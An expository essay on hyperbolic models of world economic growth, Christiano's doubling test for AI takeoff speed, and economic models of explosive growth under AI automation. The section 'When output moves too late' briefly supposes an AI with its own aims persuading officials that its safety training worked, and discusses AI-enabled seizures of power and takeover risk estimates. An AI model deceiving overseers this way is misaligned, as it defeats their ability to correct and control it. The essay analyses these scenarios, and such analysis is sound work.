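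The model has some economic basis, which Roodman illustrates with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In the first generation, reinvestment doubles all four stocks. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output reaches 4. The next generation can therefore add four units to each stock instead of one, which triples each stock from 2 to 6 and raises output ninefold to 36. In the generation after that, each stock grows from 6 to 42 and output rises 49-fold.

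Textbook models of growth avoid this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, whatever happens to output, so the steady growth in their results follows from that assumption. Roodman takes this as a reason not to dismiss the hyperbola. I think that is fair, though steady growth has described the richest countries well for two centuries.

Roodman acknowledges the model's faults. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile of what the model predicts from earlier data, so the industrial revolution looks like more than ordinary noise. Every value since 1990 is low relative to the model's predictions. Inventions also take time to spread, and *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a similar model any fixed delay prevents output from reaching infinity, although growth can still keep accelerating. When Roodman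 added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the simulated explosion turned into a collapse. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could go sharply up or down, and he doesn't treat 2047 as a forecast of infinite output.

The median date also varied from 2041 to 2060 depending on which observations Roodman included, and it was 2031 with data ending in 2000. Someone fitting the model in 2000 would therefore have found infinity 31 years away, compared with 28 years for someone fitting it in 2019. The gap shrank by only three years in nearly two decades because growth in that period was slower than the model predicted.

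### One list of doublings, two descriptions

In his 2017 blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano used De Long's estimates to list how long each doubling of world output had taken since the year 0.

| Doubling ended in | Length in years |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
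| 1995 | 20 |

Christiano reads this as gradual acceleration, with faster and slower stretches, followed by a slowdown over the last forty years. He thought acceleration would eventually resume, and sketched doubling times of 20, 10, 5, 2, 1 and 0.5 years. The first doubling in the sketch ends in 2025, but he said he had little idea whether acceleration would begin then, in 2045 or in 2075. Hanson could describe the same list as the end of the farming mode, a transition of two or three centuries, and then a new mode in which doubling times have stayed at 15 to 20 years since the Second World War.

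If you call a coming change a growth transition, you are saying that something new will cause it and that growth will then settle at a new rate, so you should be able to name the cause and the new doubling time. You can also look for early signs, because according to Hanson the new mode exists inside the old economy long before it is big enough to matter. He gives the example of science, where the number of journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when the world economy took around a century to double. In 2000 he pointed to computer hardware, which was doubling every one to two years. Such signs are suggestive at best, because Hanson also says that nearly all fast-growing industries slow down once they are limited by the size of the economy around them.

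In the hyperbolic model, growth accelerates without a new cause, as long as the feedback that has operated since the Stone Age continues. Anyone who expects growth to stay at 3% has to explain what has stopped that feedback. Growth also doesn't settle at a new rate, since each doubling should be shorter than the last, give or take some noise. A century of constant growth would therefore be strong evidence against the hyperbola, but no evidence against growth modes, because one mode can last a long time.

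An endless series of growth modes can reach a mathematical singularity, like hyperbolic growth. Suppose that every mode lasts for ten doublings and is 144 times faster than the one before. The industrial mode then lasts 63 years, the next about five months, and the one after that about a day. The durations add up to a finite time, even if the series never ends. Hanson thought it unreasonable to expect an endless series, and expected physical limits to stop growth within a few decades of the next transition.

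### Garfinkel's objections

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) is the most thorough criticism of the hyperbolic reading. Garfinkel found "very little empirical support" for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy between the beginning of farming and the twentieth century. Growth clearly sped up around the industrial revolution, but a single increase in the growth rate would explain the evidence at least as well as a hyperbolic trend.

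Garfinkel mainly objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. When Garfinkel used the standard estimates up to 1700 anyway, he got a value of *B* between roughly −0.2 and 0.5. This range is too low for Kremer's hyperbola and ends just below Roodman's 0.55. But it includes both zero, which means exponential growth, and values like 0.3, which lead to infinity more slowly, so we can't tell from data this poor which is right.

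A calculation in Christiano's reply in the comments shows how much the evidence for acceleration during the farming era depends on the population estimate for the year 0. On the usual estimates, population grew about fivefold between the year 0 and 1700. At that pace, it would have grown about 13,000-fold between 10,000 BC and the year 0. No plausible error in the ancient figures is that large, so growth must have been slower before the year 0 than after it. But suppose the estimate for the year 0 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500. The same pace before the year 0 then gives a hundredfold increase, which is quite believable, and the evidence for acceleration during the farming era disappears. Christiano accepted this, but thought it removed only one piece of support for continuous acceleration and didn't affect the rest.

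Roodman had tested the effect of bad data by making the ancient figures up to 2.7 times smaller or larger, with smaller changes for more recent dates. The median date moved only to 2050 or 2043. This suggests that errors that all go in the same direction have little effect, but the test doesn't cover the problem in Christiano's calculation, where one ancient figure is wrong and its neighbours are right.

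Hanson's estimates suffer at least as much from poor data. Growth from ten thousand people two million years ago to four million in 10,000 BC takes about 8.6 doublings, or one every 230,000 years. His doubling time for hunting therefore rests on little more than two guesses. His figure of half a million people for the period in between comes from a 1984 paper that seems to contain an arithmetic error. Roodman multiplied the paper's figures for population density and land area and got 9.65 million.

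Hanson's forecast also relies on only two transitions in human history, from hunting to farming and from farming to industry, and it is easy to find a pattern in two cases. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* similarly argues that there is no strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any pattern, and that Hanson's forecast is a best guess at what happens if they do.

Christiano objected that the modes fit the years after 1500 terribly, even though three separate exponentials have more adjustable numbers than one hyperbola and so should fit better. Garfinkel answered that a transition between two kinds of economy needn't look like a sum of two exponentials. For example, much of the population growth after 1500 probably came from the one-off introduction of potatoes and maize from the Americas. He also doubted that the figures for those years were good enough to show the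 shape of the curve. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population at the time differed by as much as 15%.

They also disagreed about causes. Garfinkel listed many differences between industrial and farming economies, including fossil fuels, education, financial institutions and organised research. Christiano replied that a long list makes a sudden jump less likely, since there is no obvious reason for so many things to change together. Garfinkel answered that they did change within the same few centuries, whether or not we know why. Christiano was more willing to accept a real break at the start of farming, because food that people grow can increase at a quite different rate from food that they find.

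The alternative to the hyperbola that Garfinkel found most likely differs from Hanson's three exponentials. In it, growth before industry followed no clean curve but could not go above some low ceiling. I find this the most believable account of the farming era, but it is the least useful for forecasting because we can't use it to predict when a ceiling will lift.

The slowdown since about 1960 is the hardest fact for the hyperbolic model to explain. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth over the last half-century "has lagged very significantly" behind the long-run trend. A reader of Christiano's post quoted a calculation that the world economy had doubled three times since 1965 while its growth rate fell from about 6% to 3.5%. Before then, apart from short fluctuations, growth had always been faster after three doublings. Another reader pointed out that Christiano's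 list overstated the slowdown, because official figures show the economy more than doubling between 1995 and 2014. Christiano explained that he had used a version of De Long's estimates that leaves out the value of new kinds of goods. The size of the slowdown therefore depends partly on how new kinds of goods are valued, but growth has not accelerated on either measure.

Roodman replies that earlier slowdowns ended too, and that this one may be a pause of a century or so, but that argument could excuse almost any failure of the hyperbolic model. A better reply starts from Kremer's mechanism, in which growth speeds up because higher output supports more people, who have more ideas. Since the 1960s richer societies have had fewer children, which has weakened the link between output and population, so the theory predicts slower growth. AI could restore this feedback if output could buy machines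 that have ideas. Hanson would call the same machines the cause of a new growth mode, so here the two vocabularies describe the same event.

Population estimates for the year 0 can't settle whether machines will do this. Christiano summarized what the historical record implies about a coming takeoff as "maybe, maybe not". He still thought this was worth knowing, because many people assume the future will resemble the last few decades, and neither reading of the record supports that. A month before von Foerster's date, Li and colleagues noted that hyperbolic growth was back, "this time as a hypothesis about software".

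## Paul Christiano's doubling test for a slow takeoff

Past growth can't show how suddenly AI would change the economy. Writers on AI call this change a takeoff, and for years they described its speed mostly with adjectives. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* (2014) predicts a "soft takeoff", in which many sectors of society adapt together to a series of small advances. It doesn't rule out a harder takeoff, in which a single AI project "goes foom", slang for improving itself to overwhelming power very quickly.

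Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) summarises his categories as decades or centuries for a slow takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and minutes to days for a fast one. But timing a takeoff requires knowing when it began and ended, and AI Impacts points out that the criteria for this are generally ambiguous.

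### Four years before one

In a February 2018 blog post, *Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano proposed a test that uses only figures for world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year interval that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. If the four-year and one-year intervals could overlap, every takeoff would be slow, because any year in which output doubles is also part of a four-year period in which it at least doubles.

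Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. The fastest doubling on Christiano's list of past doublings took 15 years, or about 4.7% a year. A "slow" takeoff therefore includes four years of growth at about four times the fastest rate the world economy has sustained, and then a year of 100% growth. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual and continuous at every point, "but you still wouldn't want to ski down it". Bostrom would call most of these "slow" takeoffs moderate.

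Hanson's imagined transition of the 2040s shows how strict the test is. The table, which assumes growth of 6% a year before 2042, compares it with an invented path that starts the same way but accelerates less sharply.

| Year | Growth, Hanson's path | Output relative to four years earlier | Growth, slower path | Output relative to four years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2042 | 8% | 1.29 | 8% | 1.29 |
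| 2043 | 14% | 1.38 | 14% | 1.38 |
| 2044 | 50% | 1.96 | 25% | 1.63 |
| 2045 | 150% | 4.62 | 40% | 2.15 |
| 2046 | 500% | 25.7 | 60% | 3.19 |
| 2047 | – | – | 100% | 5.60 |

On the slower path, output more than doubles between the end of 2041 and the end of 2045, before the first one-year doubling in 2047, so the takeoff counts as slow. On Hanson's path, output first doubles within a calendar year in 2045. At the end of 2044 it is only 1.96 times its level four years earlier, so the takeoff counts as fast, although Hanson meant this as the gradual version and people would have had a couple of years of unusual growth as warning.

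So "fast" covers a takeoff that narrowly fails the test for a slow one as well as an overnight transformation. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano saw about a one-in-three chance of a fast takeoff, even though he was the best-known defender of the gradual view. He gave the more extreme world that Yudkowsky imagined perhaps a 10–20% chance.

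### What the two sides predicted

Christiano argued for a slow takeoff because he expected merely very powerful AI to exist before incredibly powerful AI. The weaker systems might raise growth to 50% a year but not to 100%, and he thought the stronger ones would probably follow years later, not months or decades. One of his reasons was that if someone can raise the money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was probably worth someone's while to raise half as much for an AI that could transform the economy.

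A slow takeoff therefore brings large effects sooner. In Christiano's view, the most powerful AI arrives in a world that weaker AI has already changed a great deal, whereas in the fast view weaker AI matters comparatively little.

Yudkowsky replied to the post passage by passage in September 2021, in a transcript that also includes a conversation between him and Christiano. He mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone within seconds. He was happy to argue that no four-year doubling would happen before then, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counted as the one-year doubling.

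The test turned a disagreement about "slow" and "fast" into one about figures that statistical offices publish. A four-year doubling would show Yudkowsky to be wrong while there was still time to act, but if he is right, nobody will be alive to record the result. Ordinary growth today isn't evidence for either Christiano's view or Yudkowsky's, since both expect it until AI becomes much more powerful.

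Yudkowsky accepted that some weaker system always comes first, but denied that it must have a proportionate effect. The builders of a nuclear pile may need only an hour to go from 0.999 further reactions per reaction to 1.001, which is enough for a runaway chain reaction. Chimpanzee brains have most of what human brains have, yet chimpanzees have far less than a tenth of our impact on the world.

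Christiano's post responded to the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution wasn't selecting for economic usefulness, so usefulness could jump when something else changed slightly. AI developers do aim for usefulness, so they should get it in smaller steps. Yudkowsky thought this missed what the example shows about minds, that a small change in design can produce ability across a huge range of tasks. One evolutionary case is weak evidence for either view, but it does show that such jumps are possible.

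### The check against history

AI Impacts asked whether a fast takeoff, in Christiano's sense, would be unprecedented. It took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, which drew mostly on De Long. For each date, it calculated how long the latest doubling had taken and looked for an earlier doubling that had taken at most four times as long. This extends the test to any timescale, so a doubling in 100 years, for example, should follow one that took 400 years or less.

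They found two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the thousand years between 4000 and 3000 BC, but it had never before doubled in four thousand years or less. It also doubled in the six thousand years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, but no earlier doubling on record took 24,000 years or less. At the growth rate just before 10,000 BC, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

A third case came close, with output doubling in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the preceding 1,200 years. AI Impacts doesn't count it because output had doubled during the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell by about a fifth between 1100 and 1300, so some of the later growth was recovery.

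The industrial revolution passes the test easily. On Christiano's list, a 600-year doubling came before the 200-year doubling that ended in 1765, and a 100-year doubling came before the 40-year doubling that ended in 1900. Both exceptions come from the period when farming began and spread. This agrees with Hanson's finding that the change from hunting to farming was sudden and the change from farming to industry was gradual. Christiano has described his threshold as faster than historical precedent, but probably similar to the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

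The exceptions are weak evidence because they depend on the worst data in the series. The earlier exception relies on a few estimates that cover thousands of years. If output slightly more than doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC and nearly all the growth came late, it could have doubled in the four thousand years before 4000 BC, and the exception after that date would disappear. AI Impacts also added a note in May 2020 that its spreadsheet was "temporarily wrong", and the note was still there after the page's last update in September. The finding about industry is more reliable because it doesn't depend on prehistoric figures.

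### When output moves too late

Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author for the AI Impacts check, has also argued that world output is a poor measure of takeoff. He thinks people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe should care about the point of no return, when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risk. The AI abilities that cause this may differ from those that speed up the economy, and the delays before they take effect may differ too.

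For instance, an AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace most workers, but a political faction could afford to use it as a strategist. New factories and products take years to build, while a seizure of power can be quicker. Cortés, for example, conquered Mexico in two years. Governments in a cold war might keep their best systems to themselves, where they would affect the balance of power long before they affected sales. An AI with aims of its own might only have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked.

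Kokotajlo's historical example was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. A commenter disputed this with population figures for the United Kingdom, which show growth of 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% from 1500 to 1700 and 0.76% from 1700 to 1820. Even the first rate was fast. At 0.14% a year, the world's population would have multiplied about 4,000 times from 5000 BC to AD 1000, when the usual guess is about 50.

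Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced countries would be a better guide than the world's, because growth would probably speed up there first. Using their output helps with slow adoption abroad, but not if the decisive events happen inside a laboratory or a government.

He described two futures in which the test gives a misleading answer. In the first, weak AI systems spread over several years, and everyone can see the danger growing through many warning accidents. But products reach the market so slowly that growth jumps from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%, so this counts as a fast takeoff under the test. In the second, a government gathers the main computing centres and builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. The AI soon neutralises its opponents, but high costs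 and a shortage of computers hold back the economy, and output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. The takeoff therefore counts as slow, although people had little chance to respond.

Kokotajlo preferred to ask directly about the conditions that matter: whether small failures come before catastrophic ones, how varied the AI systems are, how widely people recognise the risk, how many projects share the lead, and how strange the world has become. He conceded that this definition lacks precise criteria. These conditions are more important than output, but people could argue about them for as long as they argued about "soft" and "hard" takeoffs.

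Regulation may also make output lag. Yudkowsky expects world output to stay on its trend because laws and habits keep pulling it back. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up the rest of the time, so a faster designer would change little. Governments also reject known ways to get richer, such as allowing more housing and immigration.

Christiano replied that current AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be fast to deploy, so there should be AI in between that takes an intermediate time to deploy. This is plausible for software, which companies can adopt without anyone's permission. It is less convincing for housing or medicine, where the delay may not depend on the quality of the AI. And doubling world output in four years would require growth across much of the economy.

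### Which output?

Even with perfect records, the test's result can depend on how statisticians value goods. The size of the growth slowdown since the 1960s depends on this too. AI could make the problem far worse by making some things extremely cheap.

A hypothetical economy produces $100 of goods, of which $2 is software. AI then cuts the price of software to a hundredth of what it was and people use 50 times as much, while everything else stays the same. At the old prices, the economy now produces $98 of other goods and $100 of software, so output has almost doubled, growing by 98%. At the new prices, software output has risen from 2 cents to $1, so total output has grown from $98.02 to $99, or 1%. An index that takes the geometric average of the two growth factors, 1.98 and 1.01, gives growth of 41%.

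These measures differ in how much value they assign to a 50-fold increase in software. Anyone betting on the doubling test should therefore agree on a published series in advance. The choice matters less if AI and robots expand the production of houses, food and energy along with software, since most measures would then show the growth.

### Capabilities and impact

Much of the confusion comes from using "takeoff" for two processes. The slides *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish capabilities takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human level, from impact takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI's effect on the world increases over the same period. Christiano's test measures a kind of impact.

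This ambiguity came up in the comments on the forum post *Heretical thoughts on AI*. One commenter took the post's doubts about AI's economic effects as evidence for a sudden takeoff. Another replied that those doubts were evidence only against a slow takeoff with economic consequences, because capabilities could still improve slowly without affecting output much.

The economic impact may then come all at once near the end. Suppose a job has ten steps and people must do whichever steps AI can't. If AI learns one step a year, its capabilities rise steadily for a decade, but human workers limit output until the tenth year, when output jumps.

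Estimates of how fast AI capabilities will grow also depend on which tasks are counted. In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Tom Davidson estimated the time from AI that can do 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to AI that can do all of them. He gave a 50% chance that this would take less than three years and a 25% chance that it would take less than one. For the tasks in AI research alone, the chances were about 30% and 10%. They were lower because he expects AI to automate research earlier, so by the time it can do 20% of the wider economy's tasks, it is already speeding up its own development.

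By November 2026, Mowshowitz was listing separate timelines for three things that a single "takeoff date" can't represent: an AI system with particular capabilities, an effect on the physical world, and the point of no return.

### Christiano in November 2026

Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than most of this debate assumed. He told Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in the podcast episode *Paul Christiano*, that he saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers proceeded at full speed without precautions. He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking as a private citizen.

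His evidence was mainly about AI capabilities. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he cited hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic had produced in about a month, as well as METR's finding about Anthropic. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) covers a lecture in Toronto in which he asked what would happen if machine learning had a similar surge. He acknowledged that machine learning is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but it also attracts more investment. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

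Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, found the world Christiano described remarkably close to the one he might have outlined in 2016, apart from the timing. But the timing makes a large difference to the doubling test. If superintelligence arrived in November 2027 and world output immediately began to double within a year, the takeoff would be slow only if output had already doubled since November 2023. If output grew by 3% in each of the first three years, it would have to grow by 83% in the fourth.

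On that path the takeoff is almost certainly fast by Christiano's definition, but it could be slow if superintelligence took years to transform the economy. With growth of 19% a year from November 2026, the four-year doubling would finish in November 2030, so superintelligence would have to exist for three years before output began to double within a single year. Governments, or shortages of factories, power stations and computer chips, might cause such a delay. A slow takeoff is also possible in the remaining two-thirds of Christiano's probability, in which superintelligence takes more than a year or developers never build it.

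The test still works as a definition, but it no longer measures what worries Christiano most. He told Patel that people urgently need to find out whether AI that could overthrow a government is three, six or twelve months away. World output could grow at an ordinary 3% a year during any of those periods.

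## Explosive economic growth as economists define it

Christiano's test depends on the order of two doublings. Economists who study the same prospect usually use a fixed rate instead, and call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30% a year. Tom Davidson used this threshold in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, which was trying to estimate how soon very powerful AI might arrive and wanted to know whether economics gave reason to rule out its arrival this century.

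Davidson's colleague Ajeya Cotra had already estimated when "transformative AI" might arrive, defining it as AI that drives world output to grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times as fast as now. This definition does not depend on how the system works or whether it resembles a human mind. Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100. At 20% a year, output doubles in 3.8 years, so the bottom of Cotra's range is close to Christiano's four-year doubling.

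The threshold alone would also count recoveries from disasters. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, therefore require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. If a war halved world output and output then grew by 60%, it would reach only 80% of its old peak, so the recovery wouldn't count. A short boom can still qualify, because output has to meet this requirement in only one year.

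### Davidson's case for and against

Davidson started from two records that support different forecasts. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, with no sign of speeding up. World output, however, has accelerated over the long run, and extending Roodman's model of that acceleration gives 30% annual growth within decades. Davidson didn't trust this extrapolation by itself, because higher output no longer leads to more people.

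Davidson's main argument is that AI could restore the old feedback, except that output funds AI systems instead of supporting more people. Models that economists built to explain the last century's steady growth also tend to predict explosive growth once machines can replace workers. Davidson also argues that we know too little to rule out another rise in growth, because growth has risen greatly before and has been steady for only 120 years.

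One objection is that no economy has come near 30% growth. China never sustained more than 10%, even while it was catching up with richer countries. Davidson replied that growth of 0.3% in 1400 and 3% in 1900 was also unprecedented. This is a good answer to someone who thinks 30% growth is impossible, but it isn't a reason to expect growth that fast.

In the most thorough expert survey Davidson could find, every respondent thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average below 5% a year until 2100. Their average estimate was 2.1%. But the organisers had shown them growth rates only for the twentieth century and hadn't mentioned advanced AI, so the survey mostly reflects what experts expect when they aren't prompted to consider it.

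The theory Davidson found most convincing also predicts stagnation if AI doesn't take over research. New ideas keep getting harder to find, so steady growth has required an exponentially growing number of researchers. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will grow more slowly too. Davidson concluded that explosive growth by 2100 was "plausible but far from certain". Erdil and Besiroglu report that Davidson tentatively put the probability at 30% if developers build sufficiently advanced AI.

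### Faster, ever faster or infinite

A threshold gives the speed of growth but not its shape. In 2017 Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, named two shapes of explosion, and Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, set them beside a milder possibility, a permanent rise in the growth rate like the one that came with the industrial revolution. If *g* is the growth rate of output, the milder case is simply

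*g* = *g*₁

where *g*₁ is a constant above the old rate. In a Type I explosion the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. One route to it is an economy in which machines do all the work of production:

*g* = *a* + *s* × *A*

Here *A* is what a unit of machinery produces in a year, *a* is the steady rate at which *A* improves, and *s* is the share of output that people invest. (The formula ignores wear and tear.) In a Type II explosion output becomes infinite in finite time, as in

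*g* = *c* × *Y*^*B*, with *B* above zero

where *Y* is output. This is Roodman's equation without the decay and the random shocks, and it reaches a mathematical singularity after 1 / (*B* × today's growth rate) years.

The type of explosion is a poor guide to how fast an economy grows, as some invented examples show. Suppose that in the Type I formula people invest 20% of output, each dollar of machinery produces 50 cents a year, and that output per dollar rises by 2% a year. Growth starts at 12%, reaches 22% after 35 years and passes 30% only after about half a century. If growth in a Type II explosion starts at 3% and *B* is 0.1, output becomes infinite after 333 years, but growth stays below 30% for the first 300. Steady growth of 40% a year is neither type of explosion, yet it counts as "explosive" from the first year.

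Aghion and colleagues read Vinge as predicting a Type II event and Kurzweil as predicting a Type I event. Trammell and Korinek, like Ord, don't expect real output to become infinite, and they point out that basic physics rules out eternal exponential growth as well.

### Output that buys workers

Economists call an input accumulable if higher output leads to more of it. Machines and knowledge are accumulable, because people can invest part of what they produce in more machines and research. Human workers in rich countries are no longer accumulable. Growth depends on how much output rises when all the accumulable inputs double. If output more than doubles, growth accelerates, as in Roodman's toy economy.

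A rough calculation shows how replacing labour would affect growth. Capital earns about a third of income in developed countries, which suggests that doubling the machines without adding workers raises output by about 26%. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the American economy which implies that doubling research resources eventually raises productivity by about 25%. Together these multiply output by 1.26 × 1.25, or about 1.6, which is less than double. If machines can do all the work, doubling them also doubles the workforce, and output rises by a factor of 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. Growth would still accelerate if doubling the machines raised output by only a little over 60%, so the argument can hold even if some inputs can't be multiplied.

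Growth could pass 30% even without new ideas, if artificial workers were cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu put the computing cost of matching a human brain at about $15,000 per worker, at 2023 prices. At that cost, growth in their model passes 30% if people invest about 20% of output, an ordinary rate. But their source also gives a tenfold higher estimate of the brain's computing power, which would raise the cost to $150,000 per worker, and people would then have to invest everything they produced. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would fall tenfold in a little over eight years.

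The cost of a robot body is a bigger difficulty, because the $15,000 doesn't include it. Industrial robots cost around $100,000 each. Adding that to the computing cost raises the required investment to about 83% of output, which no society would choose. The version in 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* therefore has a general-purpose robot that costs under $10,000. Any forecast of explosive growth from this mechanism depends partly on how much robots will cost.

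In the 2025 revision of their survey *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023), Trammell and Korinek found that automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically under almost any standard assumptions. The effects of automating research alone are less certain. Trammell and Korinek also show that if land, which is in fixed supply, has a 5% share of output, growth no longer accelerates forever, and the Type I explosion becomes a permanent rise in the growth rate. Even so, an economy that grew by 2% a year before automation would grow by about 27% a year after it, just under Davidson's threshold and well inside Cotra's range.

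### The hardest tenth

These results assume that machines can do all or nearly all of the work. The most important objection concerns the tasks still left to people. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries whose productivity grows quickly, such as farming, come to make up a shrinking share of the economy. Their products get cheaper, but people don't buy proportionally more of them, so spending shifts to things that are still slow and expensive to provide. Because of this effect, called Baumol's cost disease, growth depends more and more on the industries whose productivity improves least.

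A ten-task economy shows the effect. Let *x*₁ to *x*₁₀ be the amount of work that goes into each task, with 1 as today's level, and let

output = 10 / (1/*x*₁ + 1/*x*₂ + ... + 1/*x*₁₀)

Output starts at 1. Doubling the work on all ten tasks doubles output, but doubling it on only one adds about 5%, and output falls to zero if any task gets no work. Economists call such tasks complements. Machines then take over nine of the tasks, while people still have to do the tenth.

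| Machine work on the nine tasks | Output if people stay in their old numbers on the tenth | Output if everyone moves to the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 5.3 | 10 |
| 100 times | 9.2 | 53 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 92 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 100 |

Even unlimited machinery can't raise output more than a hundredfold, which matches Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for this case. Reaching that limit requires nine-tenths of the workforce to change jobs. If the last task is surgery and most people can't learn it, the limit is closer to tenfold.

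Output can grow explosively for a while even if there is a limit on its level. It would grow by 58% a year if the hundredfold rise took ten years, but by less than 10% a year if it took fifty. Afterwards, growth would fall to the rate at which people get better at the tenth task.

The limit is also extremely sensitive to how well one task can stand in for another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0.5 in the formula above. With *f* for the share of tasks that only people can do and *σ* for the elasticity, the limit is

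(1/*f*)^(1/(1 − *σ*))

Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates for the United States between 0.45 and 0.87. If people still do a tenth of tasks, output can rise to at most about 66 times its present level under the lower estimate and about 50 million times under the higher one. These estimates also describe substitution between capital and labour as a whole, which may differ from substitution between tasks. The model therefore doesn't determine how much the remaining tasks would limit output. In the model, the larger gains come later. In the ten-task economy, automating the first five tasks completely multiplies output by 4, and automating the next four multiplies it by another 25.

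*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) focuses on this delay. Computers invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. Jones, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, expects growth to accelerate only after the vast majority of such "weak links" have been automated. The 2017 paper includes a case in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. The economy gets ever closer to full automation, but it never grows faster than about 2% a year.

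Research also has weak links. Aghion and colleagues note that computers have become about a hundred billion times faster since the Second World War, while power stations have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits. A superintelligence might think of every possible improvement to a power station and still find few worth making. Ideas may also run short, and the paper points out that AI could replace human researchers without changing which ideas are there to be found.

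### How strong are the other objections?

Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine counterarguments and judged most of them "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They put the probability of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about 50%. The gap between this estimate and Davidson's 30% is larger than it looks, because theirs includes the chance that nobody builds the necessary AI. If that chance were 20%, an overall probability of 50% would imply a probability of about 63% once the AI existed.

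The objection that natural resources would limit growth is the easiest to quantify. According to Trammell and Korinek, people use energy at less than 1/5,000 of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. Land is a tighter limit, because towns and cities already cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million habitable square kilometres. If built-up land had to grow in proportion to output, 30% annual growth would use up the habitable land in about 16 years, which would cut an explosion short but not prevent it.

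On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu compare AI to nuclear weapons, which governments have controlled imperfectly because the incentives to acquire them are so strong. They also cite Britain's attempt to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated and Parliament abandoned in the 1840s. This precedent is weaker than it seems, because Britain was trying to keep a technology to itself while using it as fast as it could, whereas the objection concerns governments restricting AI at home. A delay of half a century would also matter a good deal to a forecast that ends in 2100.

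80,000 Hours claims that most arguments against explosive growth are really arguments that fully capable robot workers won't exist. This is true of the weak-link objection, which disappears if machines can do every task. But objections based on regulation, land, or customers who want a human priest or childminder would remain even if such robots existed.

### Research sectors that speed each other up

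Most of these models treat research as one activity. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) divides it into sectors that help one another. Better software speeds up chip design, for example, and better chips speed up software research. The paper identifies a technological feedback loop between research sectors and an economic feedback loop through output, since a richer economy can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together are strong enough to overcome the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

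Feedback between sectors makes an explosion possible even when no single sector could sustain one. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% in software and 0.5% in chips, and that a 1% improvement in chips leads to a further 0.6% in chips and 0.5% in software. With software alone, the gains would shrink each round and add up to only 2.5% (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ...). But if both sectors start with a 1% improvement, each gains 1.1% in the next round, then 1.21%, then 1.33%. If the effect of each sector on the other were 0.3% instead of 0.5%, the gains would shrink again. Estimates of how hard it is to make progress in one field can therefore understate the growth that would come from automating several fields together.

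In the paper's simulation, calibrated to trends in AI progress, AI does all software research, and 5% of research and production tasks elsewhere are automated. This leads to a singularity within six years. According to the paper, bottlenecks don't prevent this as long as the automation of tasks advances fast enough. Sceptics will dispute that condition. If automation stalled with a tenth of the essential tasks left, output would hit a ceiling like the one in the table. The model is also simple and assumes that software research is fully automated from the outset, so the six-year figure doesn't predict when that automation will happen.

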